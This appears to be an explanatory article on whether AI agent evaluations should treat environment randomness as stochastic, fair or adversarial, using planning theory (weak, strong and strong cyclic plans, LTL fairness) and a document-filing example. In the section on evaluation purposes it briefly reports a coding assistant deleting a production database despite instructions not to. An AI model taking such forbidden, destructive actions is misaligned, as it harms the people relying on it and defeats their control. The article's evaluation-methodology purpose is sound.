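# Should AI agent evaluations treat environment randomness as fair or adversarial?

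## What is the difference between random, fair and adversarial environments?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to call tools, read their output and decide what to do next. An agent evaluation gives the agent a task, lets it run and scores the result. The agent controls only part of what happens during the run. For example, when it sends a request to a web service, the service may answer, return an error or not respond. Computer scientists call an environment nondeterministic when the same action in the same state can have more than one outcome.

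Anyone who builds or relies on an evaluation has to assume something about how outcomes are determined. In a stochastic (random) environment, outcomes follow probabilities. In a fair environment, every possible outcome eventually occurs. In an adversarial environment, an opponent picks whichever outcome hurts the agent. These terms come from automated planning, the branch of AI that works out courses of action in advance. Planning researchers were distinguishing the fair case from the adversarial one by the late 1990s, and *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues, 2021) builds on that work ("FOND" stands for fully observable and nondeterministic).

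### A document to file

Suppose an agent must file a document with an online registry and can do so in three ways.

| State | Action | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiled | Submit | Filed (0.9), or a timeout that changes nothing (0.1) |
| Unfiled | Force submit | Filed (0.95), or the account locks for good (0.05) |
| Unfiled | Draft | Drafted (always) |
| Drafted | Send | Filed (always) |

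A state is the situation at one moment, including every detail that affects what can happen next. The four states here are unfiled, drafted, filed and locked. An action is something the agent can do in a state, and an outcome is the state that follows. People who test agents sometimes use "outcome" to mean the final state of the environment after a whole attempt, as Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* does. Below, it means the result of a single action, as it does in planning.

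A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's action in each situation. Rodriguez and colleagues use policies that depend only on the current state, which is enough for "submit until filed". A policy such as "submit twice, then switch to drafting" needs memory, because the document is still unfiled after a timeout and the state doesn't include the number of past attempts. *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2020) allows such policies by letting them depend on the whole history of states.

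A trace is one complete record of states and actions, and it can be finite or infinite. For example, "unfiled, submit, unfiled, submit, filed" is a finite trace, while a registry that times out on every submission forever produces an infinite one. No real test runs forever, but the theory needs infinite traces because fairness is a claim about them. The goal specifies which traces count as success. In the document example, a trace succeeds if it reaches the state "filed" by any route.

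The example also borrows a simplification from planning, where the agent always knows which state it is in. A timeout in the example changes nothing, and the agent knows this. Real timeouts are often harder to handle, because the registry may have accepted the document and lost only the reply, in which case submitting again might file it twice.

### Who or what picks the outcome

Under the stochastic assumption, the numbers in the table are literal probabilities. Each submission has a 0.9 chance of working, however many have failed before it, so at least one of two attempts succeeds with probability 0.99. The evaluator doesn't need to know these probabilities. Aminof and colleagues point out that they may be unavailable, may drift or may be hard to estimate, as when a robot meets an unexpected obstacle. In such cases, planners often still assume that each outcome has some probability above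 zero. An agent that keeps trying can then expect only "a finite amount of bad luck".

In a fair environment, none of an action's possible outcomes "can be skipped forever", as Rodriguez and colleagues put it. The everyday meaning of "fair" is misleading here, because the outcomes need not have equal probabilities, or any probabilities. A fair registry could time out a million times in a row. Fairness rules out only the case where the agent keeps submitting forever and the registry never accepts.

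Under the fairness assumption, repeating an action endlessly brings failures as well as successes. Aminof and colleagues note this about the action "remove block A from the table", which may succeed or leave the block where it was. The assumption doesn't constrain the outcome of an action that the agent can take only once. After one "force submit", the document is filed or the account is locked, and the agent can't try again in either case.

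Under the adversarial assumption, an opponent sees the agent's action and chooses its outcome, so *submit* times out every time and *force submit* locks the account. *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (2023) describes such an environment as one that "may always choose effects against the agent". The opponent can only choose from the list of possible outcomes, so it can't affect *draft* and *send*, which have only one outcome each.

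The opponent in an adversarial environment is often hypothetical, a way to check whether a policy works however things turn out. Sometimes it is real, such as a security team that sees a strange login and revokes the agent's credentials. *Qualitative Numeric Planning* (2019) contrasts a game against an adversary with a game against nature. In planning research, a strong plan succeeds whatever the opponent does, a strong cyclic plan succeeds by retrying if outcomes are fair, and a weak plan can succeed with luck.

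All three assumptions start from the same list of possible outcomes. If the evaluator leaves an outcome off that list, such as the account locking, the evaluation will miss it whichever assumption it uses.

### Variation from the environment and variation from the model

So far, all the uncertainty has come from the registry. Planning theory also usually places uncertainty in the environment, because a policy gives the same action every time it meets the same history. A language-model agent can act differently given the same history, because the model computes probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one) and a program called a decoder typically draws one at random. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how one different token can lead to a different tool call, which returns a different result and changes the rest of the run. The paper lists the responses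 of tools and environments, including live databases, web pages, clocks and people, as a separate layer of variation.

Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, can often make the decoder repeat its output if the model, its input and the computing conditions also stay the same. But it doesn't control the outside world, so it can't keep a web page unchanged or prevent a timeout, to use two of Hydari and Iqbal's examples.

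In the filing example, an agent that has just seen a timeout might submit again in Monday's run and force the submission in Tuesday's, even though the state is the same. If Tuesday's run ends with a locked account, the model's random sampling and the registry's 5% chance both contributed, but the final score records a single failure without separating the two causes.

Testing agents in an environment that always responds the same way isolates the variation that comes from the model. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran six models from 2024 and 2025 on 19 tasks, ten times each, with ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, so only the models could vary. On a scale where 1 means identical behaviour, the similarity between runs averaged 0.87 for the sequence of tools the agents used and 0.69 for the arguments they passed to those tools. In 60%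 of the cases where two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps.

Differences in tool arguments, such as the wording of a search query, did not predict failure, but differences in the sequence of tools did. The half of the cases with more consistent sequences came out correct 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the other half. The models are old, so the exact figures matter less than the design, which shows that variation between runs does not prove the environment is random.

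Turning off sampling does not make a test deterministic either. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. They repeated each configuration ten times with identical settings, and the gap between the best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across configurations. Scores still varied at temperature 0, where the model should always choose the most likely token. They attribute this remaining variation to the environment and to the software that serves the model, where rounding and the grouping of requests can change the result.

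Most published figures from repeated runs are mixtures of this kind. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) list where the variation can enter: unclear task descriptions, the agent's own sampling, slow or unstable services, the test framework's retry and timeout settings, and the scoring. They observe that most benchmarks do not measure these contributions explicitly. Their own statistic separates differences between tasks from differences between repeated runs of one task, but it does not separate the model's contribution to the latter from the environment's. In their experiments, a query that ran past 120 seconds counted as a wrong answer. This is reasonable for modeling deployment, where a late answer may be useless, but delays caused by a slow server can then be mistaken for inconsistency in the agent.

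The mixture is even harder to separate on the live web. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) lists geographic location, time of execution and temporary server changes as things that change an agent's behaviour between runs. For this reason, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that a wrong result on live tools doesn't by itself show that the model reasoned badly. For comparisons between models, they want every model tested under fixed, replayable or otherwise matched conditions.

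Freezing the environment has drawbacks, however. If a simulated registry always accepts the document, evaluators can't learn how an agent handles timeouts. If the simulation instead replays one recorded response for each distinct call, and the recorded response to *submit* happens to be a timeout, every retry will time out too. An evaluator who meant only to remove noise will then have made it impossible for the agent to submit the document.

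Repeated runs can also fail for a shared reason, such as leftover files or a shortage of memory, so Anthropic advises starting every attempt from a clean environment. Ten such failures provide much less information than ten independent draws from the table above, even though the recorded results look the same.

### When success is good news and when it is bad

Evaluations have different purposes. A reliability evaluation tests whether an agent does its intended work dependably. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, calls concerns about reliability and security leading bottlenecks to the adoption of agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites one incident behind such concerns, in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite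 instructions not to.

Rabanser and colleagues define reliability as a property of behaviour "under natural variation and incidental faults", and they exclude deliberate attacks. To test how agents cope with faults, they inject errors into tools with a fixed probability of 0.2. This test assumes a stochastic environment in which the evaluators choose the fault probability.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an agent could do something harmful if it tried or were told to. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading AI companies increasingly rely on outside evaluators to assess such risks before they release a model. These risks include cyberattacks and self-proliferation, in which an AI system spreads copies of itself. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for these tests, credits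 Phuong and colleagues with turning earlier proposals into working evaluations for both.

Evaluators hope the agent will succeed in a reliability evaluation and fail in a dangerous-capability evaluation. For example, they hope it can file a tenant's lease but not a forged deed that signs away somebody's house. The states, actions and probabilities can be the same in both tasks. A timeout that ends the run counts as a failure of service when the agent is filing the lease, but it can be mistaken for safety when the agent is filing the forgery. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) warns about this kind of confusion in benchmarks generally, because a low score may reflect incidental failures in the test rather than a missing ability.

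An agent with the simplest policy keeps submitting the document until it is filed. If outcomes are stochastic, with the probabilities in the table, it fails three times in a row in only one run in a thousand. If they are merely fair, it eventually files the document, but there is no limit on how long that takes. If they are adversarial, it never files the document. These results differ only because of the assumption about the registry. An evaluator who reports a pass or a fail has relied on one of these assumptions, which somebody chose, perhaps without much thought, when deciding how the simulated registry should behave. The right choice may depend on whether the evaluator hopes the agent will file the document or fears that it will.

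## Which plans succeed under each assumption?

Weak, strong cyclic and strong plans are policies that differ in how favorable the environment must be for them to succeed. An evaluator who knows the possible outcomes of every action can determine a policy's type without running the agent or knowing any probabilities.

### Weak, strong and strong cyclic plans

Daniele, Traverso and Vardi (1999), in *Strong Cyclic Planning Revisited*, defined strong cyclic plans formally and extended their approach to strong and weak plans. Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003), in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, presented algorithms for all three types and built them into a planner called MBP. They proved that the algorithms are correct and complete, which means that the algorithms return only valid plans and find one whenever one exists. In terms of traces, the definitions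 are:

- A weak plan reaches the goal on at least one trace.
- A strong cyclic plan keeps the goal within reach. From every state it can lead to, the agent can still get to the goal by following the plan.
- A strong plan reaches the goal on every trace.

Every strong plan is also strong cyclic, and every strong cyclic plan is also weak.

In the document example, forcing the submission is only a weak plan because it files the document on one trace but locks the account on another. The locked account is a dead end, a state from which the agent can no longer reach the goal.

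"Submit until filed" is strong cyclic because, after any number of timeouts, the next submission may still file the document. But the plan isn't strong, because it has an infinite trace on which every submission times out. "Draft, then send" is strong because its only trace ends with the document filed.

The plan types don't depend on how often each outcome happens. Forcing is classed as the weaker plan even though it works 95% of the time and a first submission works only 90% of the time.

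If a policy depends only on the current state, a strong plan can never visit the same state twice, because the same outcomes could then keep bringing the agent back without it ever reaching the goal. Nebel and Mattmüller (2014) point out in their university lecture course, *Principles of AI Planning*, that a strong plan therefore takes fewer steps than there are states. A policy with memory can revisit states and still guarantee success. For example, "submit twice, then draft and send" may find the document unfiled three times, but it finishes within four actions whatever the registry does. An agent can therefore retry against an opponent, as long as it eventually switches to something the opponent can't block.

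Whether an agent gives up also affects which type of plan it has. *Foundations for Generalized Planning in Unbounded Stochastic Domains* (Belle and Levesque, 2016) splits the definition of a strong cyclic plan into two conditions: the agent must always have some way to finish, and whenever it finishes it must be at the goal. An agent that submits three times and then stops may finish without reaching the goal, so its policy is only a weak plan. An agent that locks the account and then tries to log in forever fails the first condition, because it no longer has any way to finish.

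Some tasks have no strong plan. Nebel and Mattmüller give the examples of breaking a coconut, where a blow may have no effect, and building a house of cards, where any step may make it collapse. No plan can limit the number of attempts needed, although an agent that keeps trying may well succeed. The document task would also have no strong plan if the registry stopped offering drafts.

### Building a strong plan backwards from the goal

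*Strong Planning in Non-Deterministic Domains via Model Checking* (Cimatti, Roveri and Traverso) gives an algorithm for finding strong plans. Nau's lecture slides, *Planning Based on Model Checking* (2012), go through it step by step. The algorithm keeps a set of solved states, which at first contains only the goal. In each round, it looks for unsolved states that have an action whose possible outcomes are all solved. For each one, it records the action and adds the state to the set. It stops when the set includes the starting state or when a round adds nothing.

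For the document, only "filed" is solved at the start. The first round then tests all four actions:

| State | Action | Possible outcomes | All solved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafted | Send | Filed | Yes |
| Unfiled | Draft | Drafted | No, "drafted" isn't solved yet |
| Unfiled | Submit | Filed, unfiled | No, "unfiled" isn't solved yet |
| Unfiled | Force submit | Filed, locked | No, "locked" isn't solved |

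The algorithm therefore adds "drafted", with *send* as its action. In the second round, *draft* passes the test because "drafted" is now solved. The algorithm adds the starting state, "unfiled", and returns "draft, then send". It took two rounds, which is also the most actions the plan can need. No strong plan has a lower maximum, because the algorithm adds each state in the earliest round it can.

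Once "unfiled" is in the set, both outcomes of *submit* are also solved states. The algorithm still keeps *draft*, because it chooses actions only for states it hasn't yet solved. Replacing *draft* with *submit* would create a loop that an opponent could keep going forever.

Without the draft option, no round would reach the starting state, and the algorithm would report failure. Because the algorithm is complete, this would prove that no agent, however capable, could guarantee success against an opponent.

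Nau gets an algorithm for weak plans by changing one condition so that an action passes if at least one of its outcomes is solved. Both *submit* and *force submit* pass in the first round, and the algorithm may return either, even though one of them can lock the account.

### Finding a strong cyclic plan by elimination

The algorithm for finding strong cyclic plans starts with every state and action, and removes those that can't belong to such a plan. It first removes states from which the remaining actions can't reach the goal, then actions that might lead to a removed state. It repeats both steps until nothing changes.

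In the document example, the first pass removes "locked", because no action leads from it to "filed", and then *force submit*, because it might lead to "locked". The agent can still get from "unfiled" to "filed" by submitting or by drafting and sending, so a second pass removes nothing else. *Submit* stays even though it may fail, because failure leaves the agent in a state that is still good.

The algorithm needs several passes because one removal can cause another. Suppose the agent could also open an express page on which *force submit* was the only button. After the first pass removed that action, the agent could not reach the goal from the page, so the next pass would remove the page and the action that opens it.

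An agent that avoids dead ends may still never reach the goal. If the registry had a *check status* action that changed nothing, for example, the agent could repeat it forever. Nebel and Mattmüller therefore add a final step where, for each remaining state, the algorithm picks an action with at least one outcome closer to the goal. Distance is the number of steps the agent would need with perfect luck. "Unfiled" and "drafted" are both one lucky step from "filed", so drafting brings the agent no closer and the algorithm picks *submit*.

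The result is "submit until filed", even though a strong plan exists. *OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains* (Jensen and Veloso, 2000) describes a version that returns a strong plan whenever there is one, so it would return "draft, then send". (An OBDD is a diagram that stores large sets of states compactly.) Both answers are strong cyclic plans, but only "draft, then send" works against an opponent.

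A program can also build strong cyclic plans from weak ones. The one in *Using Classical Planners to Solve Nondeterministic Planning Problems* (Kuter, Nau and colleagues, 2008) first runs an ordinary planner to find a route to the goal, as if the planner could choose each action's outcome. It then runs the planner from each outcome that the route left out. If there is no route from one of them, the program rules out the action that led there and tries again.

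In the document example, the planner might first return a plan that uses *force submit* and relies on it working. The program would then check the other outcome, a locked account, find no way to recover from it, and rule out *force submit*. If the planner next returned a plan that uses *submit*, the other outcome would be "unfiled", which the policy already covers, so the program would finish. In this sense, a strong cyclic plan is a weak plan extended to handle every unfavorable outcome.

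### Why strong cyclic plans work in fair environments

The definition of a strong cyclic plan doesn't mention fairness. D'Ippolito, Rodríguez and Sardina (2018), in *Fully Observable Non-deterministic Planning as Assumption-Based Reactive Synthesis*, note that neither the original definition nor the later algorithms made this assumption explicit, although planning researchers commonly had it in mind. They supplied a formal version and proved that strong cyclic plans are the right solutions for fair environments. Rodriguez and colleagues later gave a short proof that treats the fair and adversarial cases together. For domains with finitely many states, they show that:

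- a policy is a strong plan exactly when it reaches the goal on every trace that can occur if all actions are adversarial;
- a policy is a strong cyclic plan exactly when it reaches the goal on every trace that can occur if all actions are fair.

If all actions are adversarial, any trace consistent with their possible outcomes can occur. Fairness also requires that if a trace visits a state infinitely often, each possible outcome of the policy's action in that state must follow it infinitely often.

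The adversarial half of the theorem follows almost directly from the definition of a strong plan, which is a plan that succeeds on every trace. An opponent can produce any trace, so succeeding against every opponent means succeeding on every trace.

In a fair environment, a strong cyclic plan always reaches the goal. If it ran forever without doing so, at least one state would come up infinitely often, because there are only finitely many states. By fairness, every state that can follow that one would also come up infinitely often, as would every state that can follow those, and so on. The trace would therefore visit every state that the plan can reach from there. This includes the goal, because a strong cyclic plan always keeps the goal within reach, so we have a contradiction. The plan also can't stop before reaching the goal, because the goal would then be out of reach from the state where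 it stopped.

A policy that isn't strong cyclic can lead the agent to a state from which it will never reach the goal. Fairness restricts only infinite repetition, so it doesn't rule out the finitely many steps that lead to that state. Once there, the agent fails even if every outcome occurs as often as fairness requires.

In the document example, "submit until filed" fails only if the submissions time out forever, which fairness rules out. The theorem covers environments whose actions are all fair or all adversarial, though Rodriguez and colleagues also handle mixtures. Aminof and colleagues explain that, for goals like this one, a plan succeeds under fairness exactly when it succeeds with probability one.

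Nebel and Mattmüller warn that the fairness assumption doesn't fit an opponent, because the opponent's strategy might rule out some outcomes. If a security team blocks every submission from the agent's address, "filed" may still be on the evaluator's list of possible outcomes, but retrying will never produce it.

The proof also relies on states recurring, so whether it applies depends on what the evaluator counts as part of the state. Belle and Levesque describe a task in which the agent flips a coin until it gets tails, and each head moves it to a new numbered state. The agent can always succeed on the next flip, but it never returns to an earlier state, and there is no limit on how many flips it may need.

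A registry that counts failed submissions and responds differently as the count rises creates a similar problem. The count affects what can happen next, so it belongs in the state, and each retry therefore happens in a new state. If the count can rise without limit, an endless series of timeouts never repeats a state, so it doesn't violate fairness. An evaluator who leaves the count out of the model will wrongly conclude that fairness guarantees success.

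### Favourable outcomes as a fourth assumption

Weak plans need a third assumption, which is that the environment is friendly. *The Planning Spectrum* (Pistore and Vardi, 2007) describes the three types of plan as games in which a hostile player and a friendly player choose the outcomes of the agent's actions. A strong plan succeeds even if the hostile player makes every choice, while a weak plan succeeds if the friendly player does. A strong cyclic plan succeeds if the hostile player makes any finite number of choices and the friendly player then makes all the rest.

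The hostile player can impose a million timeouts on "submit until filed", but once he hands over, the friendly player accepts the next submission. The hostile player defeats "force submit" by locking the account with his first choice, which leaves the friendly player no way to complete the filing.

When the goal is just to reach some state, adding more turns to the game produces no new types of plan, because the friendly player needs only one turn to steer the agent to the goal if it is still reachable. Pistore and Vardi find eight types when they allow any goal that linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about time, can express.

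Weak planning therefore assumes a favourable environment, one that picks outcomes to make the agent succeed. This is the mirror image of the adversarial assumption, and it gives a fourth way to treat the same list of outcomes:

| Policy | Favourable | Fair | Adversarial | Type of plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force submit | Succeeds | May fail | Fails | Weak only |
| Submit until filed | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Strong cyclic |
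| Draft, then send | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Strong |

Pistore and Vardi consider weak plans too unreliable because they rest on "overly optimistic assumptions". Their objection is reasonable when a better plan exists, but some problems have no better plan. Jensen and Veloso describe a power plant with a reactor, four heat exchangers and four turbines, any of which may break at any moment. If all the heat exchangers or all the turbines break, the reactor overheats and nobody can save the plant. Every action carries this risk, so the plant has no strong or strong cyclic plan.

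The "optimistic" planner still finds a useful policy, which is to take whatever action would restore the plant if nothing else broke. An evaluator who gave credit only for strong cyclic plans would fail even the best possible operator of this plant.

A stronger plan isn't always better. "Draft, then send" always takes two actions, while "submit until filed" takes 1.1 on average with the probabilities from the original example. Jensen and Veloso similarly note that an algorithm that always prefers strong plans may pass over a shorter plan whose best case is much more likely than its endless loop. An agent that retries may have chosen sensibly for a registry with occasional timeouts, even though an opponent could exploit the retries.

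### How hard it is to find a plan

The algorithms are fast if they are given a list of every state. Nebel and Mattmüller show that for *n* states the elimination algorithm needs at most about *n*² rounds, and each round takes a manageable amount of time.

Realistic tasks have far too many states to list. People usually describe a planning task compactly, with a set of facts that can be true or false and rules for how each action changes them. Thirty such facts allow more than a billion states. A single action can also have many outcomes. Kuter and colleagues use a test problem in which a robot moves objects around a building while a child may open or close any of seven doors after each of the robot's actions. Each action therefore has 128 possible results for the doors alone.

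*Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (Rintanen, 2004) covers the problem of deciding, from a compact description, whether a strong cyclic plan exists. If the agent can always see the full state, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, which means that an algorithm can solve it in time that grows exponentially with the description's length, and that it is at least as hard as every other problem solvable in exponential time. So no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of that length. This is proven, unlike the common belief that NP-complete problems can't be solved in polynomial time.

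Writing out all the states and running a fast algorithm on the resulting list gives an upper limit on the problem's difficulty. The problem is hard because of alternation between actions and outcomes. The plan specifies an action, the environment determines the outcome, and the plan must include a response to every possible outcome, as in a board game. Rintanen uses this alternation to show that the problem is just as hard for plans without loops, so looking only for strong plans doesn't make it easier.

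If the agent sees only part of the state, it has to keep track of every state it might be in. The problem then becomes 2-EXP-complete, which means the running time can grow as an exponential of an exponential. An agent is in this position when its request to file a document times out and it can't tell whether the document was filed.

These results cover the worst case, and planners often do much better. Kuter and colleagues compared their method with MBP on three kinds of problem. With the two best of the four ordinary planners they tried, their method was much faster than MBP on two kinds, partly because those planners avoided examining most of the states. MBP was faster on the third.

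Checking an existing policy is also easier than finding one. The evaluator only needs to follow the actions the policy picks and check that the goal is still reachable from every state they can lead to. The work is roughly proportional to the number of those states and the transitions between them. This is practical for a small simulated registry, but a coding agent with a terminal can reach too many states to list.

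### What an evaluation can learn without the model

The theorem and the algorithms determine whether a plan exists, or whether a given policy is correct, in a known model that lists every state, action and outcome. Jensen and Veloso acknowledge that planning everything in advance requires "a complete model of the world's uncertainty". Evaluators may have such a model for an environment they built, but they don't have one for the live web.

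Evaluators also lack the agent's policy. A language model contains no table of states and actions to read, so they have to infer the policy from a sample of runs. A run shows only what the agent did in the states it reached. If each submission has a 10% chance of timing out, there is a 35% chance that ten runs will include no timeout on the first attempt. The evaluators would then not know how the agent responds to one.

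Randomness in the agent makes this harder. Suppose an agent first submits normally, then after each timeout is equally likely to submit again or force the submission. It can reach the locked state, so its policy isn't strong cyclic. But with the example's probabilities, it locks the account in only about one run in 380, so a test of 100 runs has a 77% chance of missing the problem.

Even a failed run may be hard to interpret. Belle and Levesque describe another coin-flipping task, in which an agent that gets heads on its first flip will get heads on every later flip. "Flip until tails" is a strong cyclic plan with an ordinary coin, but only a weak plan here. The agent behaves the same way in both tasks, and an unlucky start looks the same to it. Similarly, an evaluator who stops a run after 20 timeouts can't tell whether the registry would have accepted the next submission or would never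 have accepted one.

One successful run proves that the goal is reachable under the agent's policy. If the evaluator recognises a dead end, one run that enters it proves that the policy isn't strong cyclic. But no number of successes can prove that a policy is strong or strong cyclic, because the next run may produce an outcome or action that hasn't yet appeared. More runs can only improve the estimate of how often the agent succeeds under the test conditions.

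Evaluators who write a small simulated environment can also use the planning algorithms to check the task before they test any agent. If the simulated registry has no draft option, for example, the algorithm will show that no strong plan exists. Every agent would then score zero against an opponent who chose the outcome of every action, so the scores wouldn't distinguish a careful agent from a reckless one.

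## When does fairness mean the same as probability?

"Submit until filed" succeeds in a fair environment, and it succeeds with probability one if every submission has the same positive chance of working. Planning researchers have often treated these two statements as interchangeable. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2020), in *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning in Nondeterministic Domains*, showed that they are interchangeable for goals that only require the agent to reach some state, but not for many goals about order or repetition. For those goals, an agent can fail in a fair environment even if it would almost certainly succeed when failures are random.

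### Writing fairness as a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL) makes it possible to state fairness exactly. An LTL formula combines facts about a single moment, such as "the document is unfiled", with words like "and" and "not" and with four operators:

| Operator | Symbol | True at a given moment if |
|---|---|---|
| Next p | ○p | p holds one step later |
| Eventually p | ◇p | p holds now or at some later moment |
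| Always p | □p | p holds now and at every later moment |
| p until q | p U q | q holds now or later, and p holds at every moment before that |

For example, the goal of filing the document is ◇filed. Operators can also be stacked. The formula □◇p means that at every moment, p is true or will be true later, so p happens infinitely often.

Aminof and colleagues use this to define state-action fairness. A trace is state-action fair if the following holds for every state s, action a and possible outcome s′:

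□◇(s ∧ a) → □◇(s ∧ a ∧ ○s′)

∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if the left side is true, so is the right". In words, if the agent takes action a in state s infinitely often, then s′ comes next infinitely many of those times.

In the document example, the state is "unfiled", the action is *submit* and the outcome is "filed". A filed document never becomes unfiled again, so the right side of the formula can't be true. The left side must therefore be false in a fair trace, so the agent submits only finitely many times. Either a submission works or the agent eventually stops submitting.

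State-action fairness is a property of a single trace and involves no probabilities. Stochastic fairness assumes that, in the environment producing the traces, each possible outcome of an action in a given state has a fixed probability above zero. A plan then counts as successful if it achieves the goal with probability one, so it may still fail on some traces if their total probability is zero.

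### Weak and strong fairness in concurrent programs

Computer scientists also use "fairness" for programs that run side by side and compete for turns. *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (van Glabbeek and Höfner, 2018) classifies a dozen versions of the idea, most of which have a weak and a strong form. Weak fairness guarantees a turn to any task that stays ready continuously from some point on. Strong fairness also guarantees a turn to any task that is ready infinitely often, even with interruptions.

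Suppose two agents share a registry login that only one can use at a time. The first agent logs out after each document and soon logs in again, so the second can get in only during the gaps. Weak fairness allows the second agent to wait forever, because the login keeps becoming unavailable, whereas strong fairness guarantees that it eventually gets in. *Principles of Model Checking* (Baier and Katoen, 2008), a textbook on checking systems against formal requirements, uses a similar example with two processes that share a lock.

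State-action fairness resembles strong fairness, with each possible outcome of an action treated as a task. But it concerns how an action turns out, while fairness between programs concerns which program moves next. An engineer can often make a system fair to its programs, for example by putting them in a queue, but an evaluator can't make the outcomes of actions fair on a website that somebody else runs.

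A guarantee that assumes fairness therefore applies only if the system behaves fairly. Otherwise, van Glabbeek and Höfner write, "all bets are off". *Justness* (2019) goes further and describes fairness assumptions as unwarranted by default.

According to the lecture slides *Fairness* (Katoen, 2007), a fairness assumption that is too strong excludes traces that could really happen. A failure is still informative, but a pass isn't, because the plan might fail on one of the excluded traces. If the assumption is too weak, a pass is informative, but the trace on which a plan fails might never happen in practice, so a failure isn't. An evaluator makes the first mistake by treating a hostile registry as fair, and the second by treating a merely unreliable registry as hostile.

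### Goals that only ask the agent to reach a state

Fairness and probability give the same result when the environment has finitely many states, the policy depends only on the current state, and the goal is to reach some target state, such as "filed". The policy then reaches the target on every state-action fair trace exactly when it reaches it with probability one.

First, the fair traces have total probability one. Suppose the agent keeps taking an action in the same state, and one of the outcomes has positive probability *p*. The chance that this outcome does not occur in the next *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The same is true of every other outcome, and there are finitely many outcomes, so the unfair traces have total probability zero. A policy that succeeds on every fair trace therefore succeeds with probability one.

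Second, suppose the policy misses the target on some fair trace. Then it isn't strong cyclic, because strong cyclic policies succeed on every fair trace. It can therefore lead the agent to a state from which the agent never reaches the target by following the policy. The route to that state has finitely many steps, each with positive probability, so the whole route has positive probability. The policy's chance of success is then less than one.

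"Force submit", for example, succeeds with probability 0.95, because it locks the account the rest of the time.

This result depends only on which outcomes have a probability above zero. If the chance that the registry accepts a submission fell from 0.9 to 0.001, "submit until filed" would still succeed with probability one, but the average number of submissions would rise from 1.1 to 1,000.

It matters that the probabilities stay fixed, or at least don't fall towards zero. Suppose the registry becomes less likely to accept a submission after each failure, so that the first works with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/9, the third with probability 1/16, and so on. Each submission could work, but the chance that they all fail is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which approaches 1/2, so an agent that retries forever has an even chance of never filing the document. The result above doesn't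 cover this registry, because its state includes the number of past failures, which can grow without limit.

### A service that alternates between answers and failures

Aminof and colleagues use an environment with three states and one action to show that fairness and probability can differ. The environment can be read as a service that is idle until the agent sends a query, then either answers or fails, and then becomes idle again.

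Suppose the task requires two answers in a row, as when an agent uploads a file in two halves and any failure makes the service discard the first half. The service returns to idle between queries, so the second answer comes two steps after the first. In LTL, the goal is ◇(answered ∧ ○○answered).

Now suppose the service alternates forever:

idle, answered, idle, failed, idle, answered, idle, failed, …

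This trace is state-action fair because the agent queries the idle service infinitely often, and both possible outcomes follow infinitely often. But the agent never gets two answers in a row, so it never completes the upload. The agent has only one action, so it has no better policy, and the task has no solution under state-action fairness.

If each query instead has a fixed probability *p* of getting an answer, the agent succeeds with probability one. When the queries are divided into consecutive pairs, each pair produces two answers with probability *p*², so the chance that none of the first *n* pairs does is (1 − *p*²)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.5, this chance is about 6% after ten pairs and less than one in a million after fifty, and the agent needs six queries on average.

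Aminof and colleagues explain that under stochastic fairness, any finite sequence of outcomes that keeps being possible will occur with probability one, whereas state-action fairness guarantees this only for single steps. An opponent bound by state-action fairness can't withhold an outcome forever but can still decide when it happens, which is enough to block the upload.

A service can alternate between success and failure without a malicious opponent. For example, a website might send requests to two servers in turn, one of which is broken. Half of all requests would fail, as they would if each had a 50% chance of failing. An evaluator who measured only the failure rate and simulated it with random faults would expect the agent to finish in about six queries, but on the real website it would never finish. The opposite error can occur if a test makes every second call fail so that its results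 are repeatable. Agents would then score zero on a task they could easily complete with random faults at the same rate.

An agent with memory can have the same problem even if its goal is only to reach a state. Suppose the agent can publish a report whenever the service is idle, and publishing always works. A careful agent queries the service until it gets two answers in a row, then publishes. With fixed probabilities, it publishes with probability one. If the service alternates between answering and not answering, the agent never publishes, although the trace is state-action fair.

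Aminof and colleagues say their result about reaching a state holds for any policy with finite memory, but this careful agent is a counterexample. The result does hold for policies that depend only on the current state. It is also correct about whether a successful plan exists, because an agent never needs memory to reach a state with probability one. But a language-model agent usually has memory, since its input includes earlier steps of the run. An evaluator judging a particular agent therefore can't assume that fairness and probability lead to the same verdict, even for a simple goal.

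### A mistake in published algorithms

Aminof and colleagues found that three published planning papers had confused the two kinds of fairness. The papers are by Patrizi, Lipovetzky and Geffner (2013), De Giacomo and Rubin (2018), and Camacho and McIlraith (2019). De Giacomo and Rubin also co-wrote the correction. All three papers rely on a common method for simplifying a complicated goal.

The method adds a tracker, a small machine that reads the trace and records progress towards the goal. For the upload, the tracker needs three values: neither half stored, one half stored, and done. The method then pairs each environment state with each tracker value, which gives states such as "idle, one half stored". The goal in this combined environment is to reach "done", so an ordinary algorithm for strong cyclic plans can solve the problem.

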